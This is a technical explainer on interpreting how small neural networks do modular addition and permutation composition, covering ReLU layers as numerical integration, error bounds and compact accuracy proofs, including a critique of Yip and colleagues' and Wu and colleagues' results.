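Other researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. They argue that all of these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are neighbours on its circle, and combining neurons of different frequencies narrows the groups down to one answer.

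The theory also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their formula implies that with six randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. Nanda and colleagues had found three to five frequencies in networks trained on the same modulus, though those frequencies were learned rather than chosen at random.

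In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by treating all the neurons that belong to one representation as a single geometric object. Across hundreds of circuits, they find that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention learn equivalent shapes, and they reject the claim that the two designs lead to different algorithms.

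Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues describe theirs as a template that allows different low-level implementations, and at the level of the template the clock and pizza algorithms can be the same. A proof about a particular network needs the lower-level details, because a factor such as |cos(k(a−b)/2)| determines how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. The theorem about frequencies doesn't help, since it assumes that the logits are already an exact sum of cosines. For a trained ReLU layer, someone still has to show from the weights that the neurons' outputs add up to such a cosine, and bound the error. Yip and colleagues do this by treating the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral.

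## How does a ReLU layer add numbers by approximating an integral?

Quadrature approximates an integral by adding up the function's values at finitely many points, each multiplied by a weight. According to Yip and colleagues, the MLP layer of a constant-attention transformer does this. Each neuron supplies the value of a curve at one point, and the area under the curve is exactly the cosine that the algorithm needs.

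The network they analysed most closely trained on 80% of the pairs and answers all 3,481 correctly. The path that bypasses the MLP layer contributes little to its logits, so they leave it out. The logits are then approximately

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ Wᵢ(c) · ReLU( ½uᵢ(a) + ½uᵢ(b) )

Here uᵢ(a) is the contribution of the number a to neuron i's input, and Wᵢ(c) is the weight from neuron i to answer c. The same function uᵢ applies to both numbers because constant attention treats their positions the same way.

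### What the weights look like

Each neuron's weights are close to cosines:

uᵢ(a) ≈ rᵢ cos(ka + φᵢ) and Wᵢ(c) ≈ r′ᵢ cos(kc + ψᵢ)

For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. A neuron's input and output frequencies are almost always the same. This network uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, so its 512 neurons fall into four groups. Frequency 12 means k = 2π · 12/59.

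Within a group, neurons differ mainly in their phases, and the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. At frequency 12, a line of slope 2 explains over 99% of the variation. A neuron with phase φ responds most strongly when k(a+b)/2 equals −φ. Because of this doubling, its output weight is greatest when kc equals −2φ, so it gives the most support to the answer c that equals the sum a+b it responds to most.

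*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how training produces this match. Averaged over all pairs with the same sum j, a ReLU neuron's output is proportional to |cos(kj/2 + φ)|, at least when the modulus is large. The main wave in this function is cos(kj + 2φ), so early in training the gradient pulls the output weights towards phase 2φ. For squared activations and small initial weights, the paper proves that the input and output phases rotate until the output phase is twice the input phase. The weights also grow faster as the phases approach this match.

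The phases in each group cover the whole circle. At frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons.

### From a sum to an integral

For a neuron of frequency k, the sum of the two cosines in its input equals a product:

½rᵢ [cos(ka + φᵢ) + cos(kb + φᵢ)] = rᵢ · cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)

The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group. Since ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for positive c, its size comes out of the ReLU and only its sign stays inside. A negative sign has the same effect as adding π to every phase φᵢ. That adds 2π, a full turn, to the output phases and leaves the output weights as they were. With phases all around the circle, the sign therefore makes almost no difference, and the group contributes

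|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ combines the neuron's input and output amplitudes. With enough neurons, the sum is close to a multiple of an integral over all phases, and this integral has an exact solution:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

To derive it, let θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. The first cosine becomes cos θ, and the second becomes cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)). Since the integrand repeats every 2π, the limits can stay at −π and π. The second cosine expands into

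cos 2θ · cos(k(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(k(a+b−c))

The sine term integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. That leaves cos(k(a+b−c)) multiplied by the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. The ReLU is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and inside it

∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ (2 − ⅔) = ⅔

The substitution also shows why one calculation can cover every pair of numbers. Changing a + b shifts all the neurons around the circle by the same angle, so they exchange positions but the group as a whole looks the same. Together with the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, this gives the logit formula of the pizza algorithm.

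The ReLU is essential. Without it, the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over the full circle is zero. One can write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2, and the linear half x/2 then contributes nothing to the integral, so the whole ⅔ comes from the absolute half |x|/2. (An appendix by Yip and colleagues displays these two results the wrong way round, although its text has them right.)

An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* is consistent with this. The paper trained a two-layer ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. Unlike the other functions, x and x³ have no even part, meaning a component that stays the same when x changes sign.

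The symmetry argument also works for other activation functions. In another appendix, Yip and colleagues show that the integral always equals cos(k(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. Nonnegative neuron outputs don't guarantee that the right answer gets the highest logit, although Yip and colleagues state that they do. If a neuron's output were concentrated around θ = π/2, where cos 2θ is −1, the factor would be negative and the right answer would get the lowest logit.

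### Neurons as rectangles

The approximation treats each neuron in a group as a rectangle, with the rectangles lined up in order of phase. Each rectangle's width is the neuron's weight wᵢ, scaled so that the widths sum to 2π, and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. The sum over neurons is the total area, with rectangles below the axis counting as negative. A different input or candidate answer changes the heights but not the widths.

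Take a + b = c = 0, so that c is the right answer and the curve is ReLU(cos φ) · cos 2φ. Suppose eight neurons have equal weights and phases at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The curve has height 1 at the 0° neuron. The neurons at ±45° are active but add nothing because cos 2φ is zero there, and the other five output zero. Multiplying the total height of 1 by the spacing between phases, 2π/8, gives 0.785, compared with an exact integral of 0.667.

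With sixteen neurons, the two at ±22.5° add 0.653 each and the two at ±67.5° subtract 0.271 each. The heights sum to 1.765, and the area is 2π/16 × 1.765 = 0.693.

The result depends on where the phases fall. In this example one neuron is exactly at the peak of the curve, but for other sums the peak can lie halfway between two neurons.

| Evenly spaced neurons | One neuron at the peak | Peak halfway between two neurons |
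|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 | 0.601 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
| 32 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Exact integral | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Doubling the number of neurons cuts the error to about a quarter. With 116 evenly spaced neurons, it would be negligible.

The trained network's phases are much less regular than this, though Yip and colleagues describe them as "roughly uniform". At frequency 12, the gaps between phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049, which makes them about as uneven as the gaps between random points on a circle. With 116 random phases and the same weight for every neuron, the sum would typically be off by around 30%. The network's error is only 3% to 5%, so its phases and weights can't be an arbitrary random sample.

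A likely explanation is that accuracy doesn't require even gaps. If we expand ReLU(cos θ) into a series of cosines, each unwanted term in the sum contains a weighted average, over the neurons, of the cosine or sine of some multiple of φ. The terms for high multiples are small, so accuracy mostly requires the averages for the first few multiples to be close to zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that in its ReLU network the averages for φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ are close to zero. Training could achieve this while leaving the gaps between neighbours irregular.

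In an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) claim that this account overturns the idea of neurons as on-off switches that test for features. Evidence from one small task is not enough to support that claim, and the two views are partly compatible. Each neuron here still switches on for a particular range of sums, but only the outputs of the whole group, added together, approximate the cosine well.

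### The infinite-width lens

Yip and colleagues call the general method the infinite-width lens, because it treats a finite layer as an approximation to one with infinitely many neurons. For an input x, suppose that the layer's output is a sum of terms wᵢ f(x; ξᵢ), where ξᵢ is a number that marks neuron i's position. Replacing the sum with an integral over ξ requires three conditions:

1. The neurons lie along a line or curve, at least locally, so that a single number ξ gives a neuron's position.
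2. Each neuron's weight wᵢ is roughly proportional to the space it covers, which is half the distance between its two neighbours.
3. The function f changes little from one neuron to the next, whatever the input.

If someone can also solve the integral, they get a formula for the layer's output without running the layer. The third condition makes it possible to bound the error for all inputs at once.

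In the modular addition network, ξ is the input phase φ. The first condition depends on the regularities in the weights. Two neurons with the same frequency could have the same φ but different ψ, and placing them would then take two numbers. Here φ alone is enough because ψ is close to 2φ. The third condition holds because the slope of the curve is always between −2 and 2. The height can therefore change by at most about 0.11 across an average gap of 0.054, compared with a largest possible height of 1.

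The second condition is the weakest of the three here. When Yip and colleagues centre each rectangle on its neuron's phase, some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps. They suggest that surpluses and shortfalls in neighbouring regions partly cancel, but they don't know how to calculate this efficiently.

The integral can also run over two phases. In networks such as Gromov's, each neuron has two input phases, φ₁ and φ₂. *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs*, a LessWrong post, proposes a ReLU formula for this case with the same phase condition as Gromov's. The theorem for random phases in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* amounts to estimating the corresponding integral over both phases by random sampling.

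The separate phases also remove the pizza algorithm's weakness, which is its dependence on a − b. When φ₁ and φ₂ each cover the whole circle, so do the angles ka + φ₁ and kb + φ₂, whatever a and b are. The double integral is therefore a constant times cos(k(a+b−c)). In the constant-attention transformer, both numbers must use the same phase, which produces the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|.

### The component at twice the main frequency

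The clock formula lacks this factor but still fits the complete network's logits better than the pizza formula does, because of a smaller component in the neurons' inputs.

In almost every neuron, the second-largest component has twice the main frequency. For neurons of frequency 12 it has frequency 24. For those of frequency 22 it has frequency 15, because 44 and 15 add up to 59 and give the same cosine at whole numbers. Its phase is about 2φ + π. With v = cos(k(a−b)/2) and θ defined as before, the neuron's input is then proportional to

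v · cos θ − β · (2v² − 1) · cos 2θ

where β is the size of the second component relative to the first, and 2v² − 1 equals cos(k(a−b)).

In the main text, Yip and colleagues put the second component through a ReLU of its own, which gives a contribution of

−(π/2) · β · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

This has the same form as the compensating term from Zhong and colleagues' accompanying circles. But the network applies a single ReLU to the sum of the two components, which can give a different result. An appendix corrects this by keeping both components and a constant inside one ReLU. It shows that the result is still cos(k(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b, but doesn't derive the factor.

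The ReLU splits into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and the shortcut gives the right term for the linear half. That half contributes nothing at the main frequency but passes the second component on unchanged. The linear half's contribution to the factor is exactly −(π/2) · β · cos(k(a−b)), the same as in the main text. The shortcut is wrong only for the absolute-value half, where the second component alters the response to the first.

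The effect is large even if the second component is small. If the main frequency accounts for 96% of the variance in a neuron's input, β is at most about 0.2. The table shows the factor for β = 0.2, ignoring the constant.

| Size of v | Main component alone | With second component: absolute half | With second component: linear half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.037 | 0.289 | 0.326 |
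| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.088 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.629 | −0.314 | 0.315 |

The main component alone gives a factor that ranges from 0 to 0.667. The total stays between about 0.31 and 0.48, much closer to the constant factor of the clock formula. The absolute half of the ReLU still follows the pizza pattern fairly closely, which fits a further measurement by Yip and colleagues. When they keep only that half, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance and the clock formula explains 85%.

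The table also shows that the second component lowers the factor when the two numbers are close together on the circle, so it makes the network's margin more even but doesn't increase it everywhere. An appendix suggests that the component helps in both cases, but that conclusion depends on mistakenly squaring a negative coefficient.

Networks trained in other ways may not develop this correction. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, ReLU neurons that start with a single frequency acquire small input components at three and five times that frequency, but not at twice it. A square wave is a sum of cosines at odd multiples of one frequency, so these neurons' input weights resemble the near-square ones in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*.

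One possible reason is that the modulo-23 network uses all eleven available frequencies, so some can compensate for others when v is small. For such a network with squared activations, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that the remaining weakness is a peak at each of the wrong answers 2a and 2b. These peaks are half as high as the one at the right answer, so the network still answers correctly.

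## How tight is the bound proved for the ReLU layer, and what does it omit?

Replacing the sum over neurons with an integral shortens a proof only if there is a way to bound the resulting error without evaluating the sum for every input. Yip and colleagues bound it with one short calculation per neuron. For the four frequencies in their main network, the bounds on relative error range from 48% to 70%, while the true errors are 3% to 5%. These bounds apply to an idealised version of the MLP layer and don't prove that the network adds correctly.

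### Bounding the error box by box

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues take the rectangles for one frequency and lay them edge to edge around the circle, in order of phase. The rectangle for neuron i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ and has height h(φᵢ), where h is the curve. The rectangles cover the circle exactly once, but a rectangle doesn't always lie over its neuron's phase φᵢ.

Since the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, the curve at any point x in box i is within 2|x − φᵢ| of the box's height. Integrating this over the width of the box gives the most that the box can contribute to the error:

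- (vᵢ − φᵢ)² + (vᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ)², if φᵢ lies inside the box
- |(vᵢ − φᵢ)² − (vᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ)²|, if φᵢ lies outside it

A box of width 0.054 centred on its phase contributes at most 0.0015. If the phase is 0.1 away from the centre, the same box can contribute 0.0108, about seven times as much.

Yip and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round. As printed, their formula gives zero error for any set of evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, but with eight neurons the true error can be 18%. If the code behind their published figures contains the same mistake, those figures need recomputing.

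A second source of error is that the output phases ψᵢ are only approximately 2φᵢ. Changing the angle inside a cosine changes its value by at most the same amount, so this adds no more than

Σᵢ wᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|

with the weights wᵢ scaled to add up to 2π.

Neither expression contains a, b or c. The limit on the slope is the same for every input and candidate answer, so one calculation covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations.

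The calculation takes a few operations per neuron, so its length is linear in the number of neurons. Sorting takes slightly longer, but the proof can include the sorted order, which takes one pass to check. The proof can also state where on the circle the first box begins. Yip and colleagues choose this starting point to make the bound as low as possible.

Evaluating the sum for each of the 59 values of a + b gives the true error. The shortcut reduces the computation by a factor of about 59 here, and would reduce it by more for a larger modulus.

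### The proved error and the true error

In their main results, Yip and colleagues apply the bound only to the absolute-value half of the ReLU, because the linear half integrates to zero. The integral with |x| in place of the ReLU is (4/3) cos(k(a+b−c)).

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
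| Proved error before dividing by 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Part of it due to the output phases | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The 0.85 is the average error from assuming that the sum is always zero, so a relative error of 1 is no better than a guess made without looking at the network. All four bounds are below 1, which is what Yip and colleagues mean by non-vacuous, but they are 11 to 16 times the true error.

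Splitting the ReLU helps in two ways. The integral for |x| is twice the one for the ReLU, while the limit on the slope is the same, so the error is smaller relative to the integral. The curve for |x| also repeats every half-turn, so neurons on opposite sides of the circle sample the same point. Folding the circle in half therefore lets all the neurons cover a range of π with narrower boxes. At frequency 12, folding lowers the proved bound on the error from 0.73 to 0.59.

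A complete proof still has to deal with the linear half separately. The sum over actual neurons doesn't cancel perfectly. Yip and colleagues find by brute force that it can be off by up to 0.06 on the same scale, but they don't prove a bound for it.

An appendix repeats the calculation for the ReLU without splitting it. The integral is then half as large, so assuming it is zero gives an average error of only 0.42.

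| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved error with folding | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Proved error without folding | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average error from assuming zero | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Even with folding, the bound for frequency 12 is vacuous by this standard, which is strict because it compares a worst case with an average. For the right answer, the integral is always 0.67, so an error of 0.55 would still leave the sum positive.

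But it is doubtful that folding is legitimate here. Yip and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the curve repeats every half-turn, but the curve for the unsplit ReLU repeats only every full turn, because a neuron and its opposite are never active together. Without folding, none of the four bounds is better than assuming zero. The split therefore seems necessary for this method to give a useful result.

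Peer review might have caught problems like these, but the paper appears to exist only as a preprint. Yip's entry in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, and Gross's own list, *Papers and Presentations*, both list this work only in its earlier workshop version. The index is not out of date, since it includes a 2025 conference paper by Gross.

### Why the bound is so loose

The method adds up the largest possible error of every box, as if all the errors had the same sign. But the curve is usually above the box on one side of the phase and below it on the other, and much of the error cancels.

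For n evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, the bound is 2π²/n. With eight neurons, the bound is 2.47, while the true error for the ReLU is at most about 0.12. With 32 neurons, the bound is 0.62 and the true error is less than 0.01. Doubling the number of neurons halves the bound but reduces the true error to about a quarter, so the bound gets looser relative to the true error as the layer gets wider.

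Uneven phases loosen the bound further. Where neurons crowd together, their boxes need more room than the phases occupy, so the boxes further along are shifted away from their own neurons. The bound would be 0.17 for 116 evenly spaced neurons, but it is 0.59 for the trained neurons of frequency 12, before folding and without the phase error.

Gross told Filan that "the bounds are actually not that tight" and attributed this to a gap in understanding. The researchers know which phases the network uses, but not why those phases approximate the integral so well or why overestimates in some places tend to offset underestimates in others. Centring the boxes on their neurons' phases hasn't helped, because the bounds Yip and colleagues could prove that way were too crude.

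It may be possible to account for the cancellation with little computation, because the error depends on weighted averages of cos mφ and sin mφ, each of which takes one pass over the neurons to compute. One could calculate these averages for the first 40 terms in the cosine series of |cos θ| and assume the worst case for the rest, which can contribute at most 0.05 on the scale where the integral peaks at 1.33. The resulting bound would again hold for every a, b and c. At p = 59 this saves little computation over evaluating all 59 sums, but the number of passes needed for a given accuracy wouldn't grow with the modulus. The bound's tightness would depend on the averages in the trained network, which Yip and colleagues don't report.

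Treating the phases as random requires many more neurons to guarantee anything. The proof of the random-phase theorem in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses the fact that each neuron contributes between −2 and 2 to a logit, then bounds the probability of a large deviation in any of the p logits. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent terms strays far from its expected value. With this range, p = 59, the four frequencies above and the proof's margin of error, it guarantees nothing, even for a single pair of numbers, until the layer has roughly 68,000 neurons. The box method gets a non-vacuous bound from about 116 neurons at frequency 12 because it uses the network's actual phases.

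### Other training runs

To check whether the main network was typical, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, except in neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. The rest of the analysis covers only the 100 networks without mismatches.

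These networks give 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 295 of them (82%) all the true errors are below 0.1. For those 295, the median proved bound is 0.40, and 99% of the bounds are below 0.85, the error for assuming zero. The main network's bounds of 0.40 to 0.59 are no better than this median, so it evidently was not picked for its tight bounds.

The match between phases is less consistent. In 78 of the 100 networks, the input phase explains more than 90% of the variation in the output phase at every main frequency. Only 54 networks meet the paper's criterion for phases spaced more evenly than random points, which is that the average gap exceeds the standard deviation of the gaps. Since the true error is small in far more than 54% of the combinations, evenly spaced phases can't be the main reason for the accuracy.

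Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained models. This is well supported for individual frequencies in the 100 selected networks but less clear for whole networks. The 63 combinations of network and frequency that fail the test could be spread over as many as 63 of the 100 networks, which would leave only 37 of the original 151 passing at every frequency.

### What a complete proof would have to add

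The workshop paper by Yip and colleagues describes the interpretation as preparation for proof-based verification. The later bound is not yet a compact proof of accuracy, because it limits the error in each frequency's sum, whereas accuracy depends on whether the right answer has the highest logit after the network adds up all the frequencies.

Suppose that a = b, so that all four factors |cos(k(a−b)/2)| equal 1, and that the four groups of neurons have equal weight. On the scale where each integral peaks at 1.33, the right answer should get a logit of 5.33. The strongest competitor, the answer 19 away, should get 2.52, which is 2.81 lower. But the four proved error bounds add up to 1.86 for each logit, or 3.72 for the two together, so they don't rule out a higher logit for the wrong answer.

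Bounding the difference between the two logits directly would work better, because the same neurons contribute to both and part of the error cancels. The possible error in the difference is then about 1.81, which is small enough to settle this case. Yip and colleagues don't attempt this calculation, and it would be harder for pairs where some of the four factors are close to zero.

The linear running time doesn't include verifying that the phases and weights used in the calculation describe the network's actual matrices. The direct way to check this is to compute every neuron's input for each of the 59 numbers, and multiplying by the first MLP matrix alone takes about 3.9 million operations. Yip and colleagues leave a faster check to future work, though they expect it to be relatively straightforward. Gross told Filan that the method roughly reaches the linear-time target for this part of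 the network. That is a fair description of the integration step, but the paper doesn't reach the target for the whole layer.

The idealised layer also leaves out several parts of the real one. Yip and colleagues list the biases, the second number's direct path into the MLP layer, and contributions that reach the logits without passing through the MLP layer. They also leave out the error in the linear half of the ReLU and every component of a neuron's input except its main frequency.

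The largest of these omissions is probably the component at twice the main frequency, which supplies most of a frequency's contribution to the logits when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

Yip and colleagues propose including the missing parts by treating each matrix as the sum of an idealised matrix and noise. If noise changes the input to |x| by ε, the output changes by at most |ε|, which gives a simple bound on the error. But the second component can be 20% as large as the first. If every neuron is off by 0.2 in the worst direction, the total error is 0.2 × 2π = 1.26, almost as large as the integral's peak of 1.33. A useful proof would therefore have to include the second component in the integral, as an appendix already does symbolically, and apply the worst-case bound only to the rest.

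## Has the accuracy of a whole network with a ReLU layer been proved compactly?

Whole-network accuracy has been proved compactly for networks slightly simpler than the modular addition transformers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, each with a single ReLU layer, to combine permutations of five objects. They proved that 45 of the networks answer at least 95% of all inputs correctly, and checking each proof takes about a third as long as trying every input. They could not guarantee any level of accuracy for roughly half of the networks.

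### Groups and matrices

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Their order can affect the result, unlike in modular addition.

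A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Suppose the three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Every rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, so a 2 × 2 matrix describes it. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. Its matrices permute the three corners. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute in this way.

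Their main experiments use S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. In place of the triangle, it has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The input is a pair of permutations x and y, which makes 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The right answer is xy, the result of doing y and then x. Each network has 128 neurons and computes

logit(z | x, y) = B(z) + Σᵢ Wᵢ(z) · ReLU( Lᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(y) )

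Here Lᵢ and Rᵢ are neuron i's weights for the two inputs, Wᵢ(z) is its output weight for the answer z, and B(z) is a constant called the bias. The network has no attention layer and no path around the ReLU.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Two groups of researchers had already reverse-engineered such networks and reached different conclusions. According to Wu and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) observed that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation. They proposed that the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. But they treated the ReLU layer as a black box, so they didn't explain how ReLUs multiply two matrices. Yip and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier accounts of modular addition.

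Stander and colleagues (2024) observed instead that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant across large sets of permutations called cosets. For example, Lᵢ(x) might depend only on which object x moves into place 2. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when xy is in a certain set, such as the permutations that move the object in place 4 to place 2. Otherwise, the neuron raises the logits of the answers outside that set. Wu and colleagues point out that many different weights fit this description, including some that would make a poor network. The account also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice.

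The observations behind the two proposed mechanisms are compatible, although *Evaluating Explanations* calls the mechanisms themselves "mutually inconsistent" and uses the case to argue that researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have both observed properties exactly when the weights come from projecting a ρ-set onto a single direction. For those weights alone, the new account is therefore just the two old ones combined. It adds a description of how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons work together.

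### How neurons rule out wrong answers

For the four-dimensional representation of S₅, the new account takes a simple form. Give each of the five places a number, a₁ to a₅. The circuit has one neuron for each possible move from a place j to a place i, which makes 25. (In trained networks, several neurons often share one of these roles.) The neuron for the move from j to i outputs

ReLU( aₚ − a_q )

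where p is the place from which x moves an object into place i, and q is the place to which y moves the object from place j. If p and q are the same, then xy really does move the object from j to i, and the neuron outputs zero. If they differ, the neuron may be active, and it then lowers the logits of all answers that contain this move relative to the others.

The right answer contains only correct moves, so it never gets a penalty. The differences aₚ − a_q over any answer's five moves add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, a wrong answer has at least one nonzero difference, so at least one must be positive, and the answer gets a penalty.

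The size of the penalty depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how z deviates from the right answer. The table shows this for three objects, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and a₃ = −1.

| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Penalty for z |
|---|---|
| No change (z is the right answer) | 0 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Either of the two three-way rotations | 2 |

The six candidate answers get these six penalties in some order, whatever x and y are. The right answer therefore leads by exactly 1 on all 36 inputs, and running a single input is enough to find this out.

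Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, which means that changing either input only rearranges the same logits among the answers. The trained networks have this property approximately, though the architecture doesn't enforce it.

A trained network adds up several such circuits, each for a different representation. One representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Two neurons and the bias are enough to implement it, which explains why the bias is large.

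The account also explains a puzzle in the data of Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two irreducible representations of dimension four, but networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest ρ-set for the more common one has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 vectors and its circuit takes 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches the order of how often networks learn them, while ranking them by dimension doesn't. This evidence for the account doesn't rely on the proofs.

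### Using the symmetry in a proof

The proof program receives the network's weights and a set of labels that state which representation and which vectors each neuron uses. Wrong labels can lower the bound but can't make it false. The program then works in four steps:

1. It checks that the labelled vectors form ρ-sets, that all neurons of a representation use the same numbers a, and that every pair of vectors has the same total weight. It then builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
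2. It runs the idealised network on one input and records the margin M by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. Because of the symmetry, M is the same for every input.
3. For each pair (x, y), it computes an upper bound D(x, y) on how much of this margin the real network could lose.
4. It counts the pairs for which M is greater than D(x, y). The real network must answer all of these correctly.

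The third step would take as long as brute force if the program computed all 120 logits for every pair. Instead, it runs both networks only as far as the neurons. Let h be the list of neuron outputs in the real network and h̃ the list in the idealised one, and mark the idealised weights in the same way. No logit can then differ between the two networks by more than

max ‖W − W̃‖ · ‖h‖ + max ‖W̃‖ · ‖h − h̃‖ + max |B − B̃|

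where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and each maximum is over the candidate answers. To get D(x, y), the program adds the exact difference in the right answer's logit, which is cheap to compute because only one answer is involved.

Brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the size of the group, and the proof takes time proportional to m|G|². For S₅, the proof should therefore be 120 times faster, with about 1.8 × 10⁶ operations instead of 2.2 × 10⁸. The measured times were 2.20 seconds for brute force and 0.75 seconds for the proof, so constant factors and overhead must offset most of the speedup at this size.

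The proof still applies the ReLU to all 14,400 inputs, though it saves time on the output weights by not computing every logit for every input. Because of the symmetry, the idealised network's ReLU layer needs only one run, but the proof goes through every input pair to compare the idealised network with the real one. The proof therefore falls short of the linear-time target that Yip and colleagues set. A network of this size has about 46,000 input and output weights once the embeddings are merged into them. Adding the 14,400 inputs gives a target of around 60,000 operations, about 30 times fewer than the proof takes.

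Wu and colleagues also derive a looser distance bound that doesn't require running the neurons on pairs. Because a ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers, bounds on the weights are enough, and the computation takes time proportional to m|G|. Their reported accuracy results use the slower, tighter bound.

Gross, one of the paper's authors, distinguished in the interview with Filan between explaining how the idealised weights compute the right answer and showing that the real network is close to them. The mathematics of the idealised weights is specific to each task. The comparison with the real network consists of "fiddly matrix multiplication", but Gross said the techniques his team developed for Max-of-K worked unchanged in the papers on modular addition and groups.

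### Where the proof works

| Proof, for 100 networks trained on S₅ | Growth rate | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | m\|G\|³ | 100% |
| ρ-sets | m\|G\|² | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, only the 55 networks that fit the account | m\|G\|² | 91.7% |
| Cosets | m\|G\|² | 0% |

The mean bound of 50.4% is misleading because hardly any network has a bound near it. The bound is close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The figures in the table imply that the 45 networks that don't fit the explanation add almost nothing to the mean. All 100 networks are almost perfectly accurate, so a bound of 0% reflects a gap in the explanation.

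Wu and colleagues found two ways that networks depart from the account. In some networks, the numbers a vary from neuron to neuron. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a worse solution. Other networks lack neurons for some pairs of vectors. In either case, changing the input no longer just swaps the neurons' roles, so running the network on one input doesn't determine the margin on the others. Wu and colleagues speculate that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition network approximates an integral.

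Wu and colleagues count these failures as a success for compact proofs, because the method gave no guarantee for networks they didn't understand. This partly follows from the method's design, since the proof can't use the symmetry unless both conditions hold. Still, the weights of all 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, and the failed bounds led Wu and colleagues to the differences between the networks.

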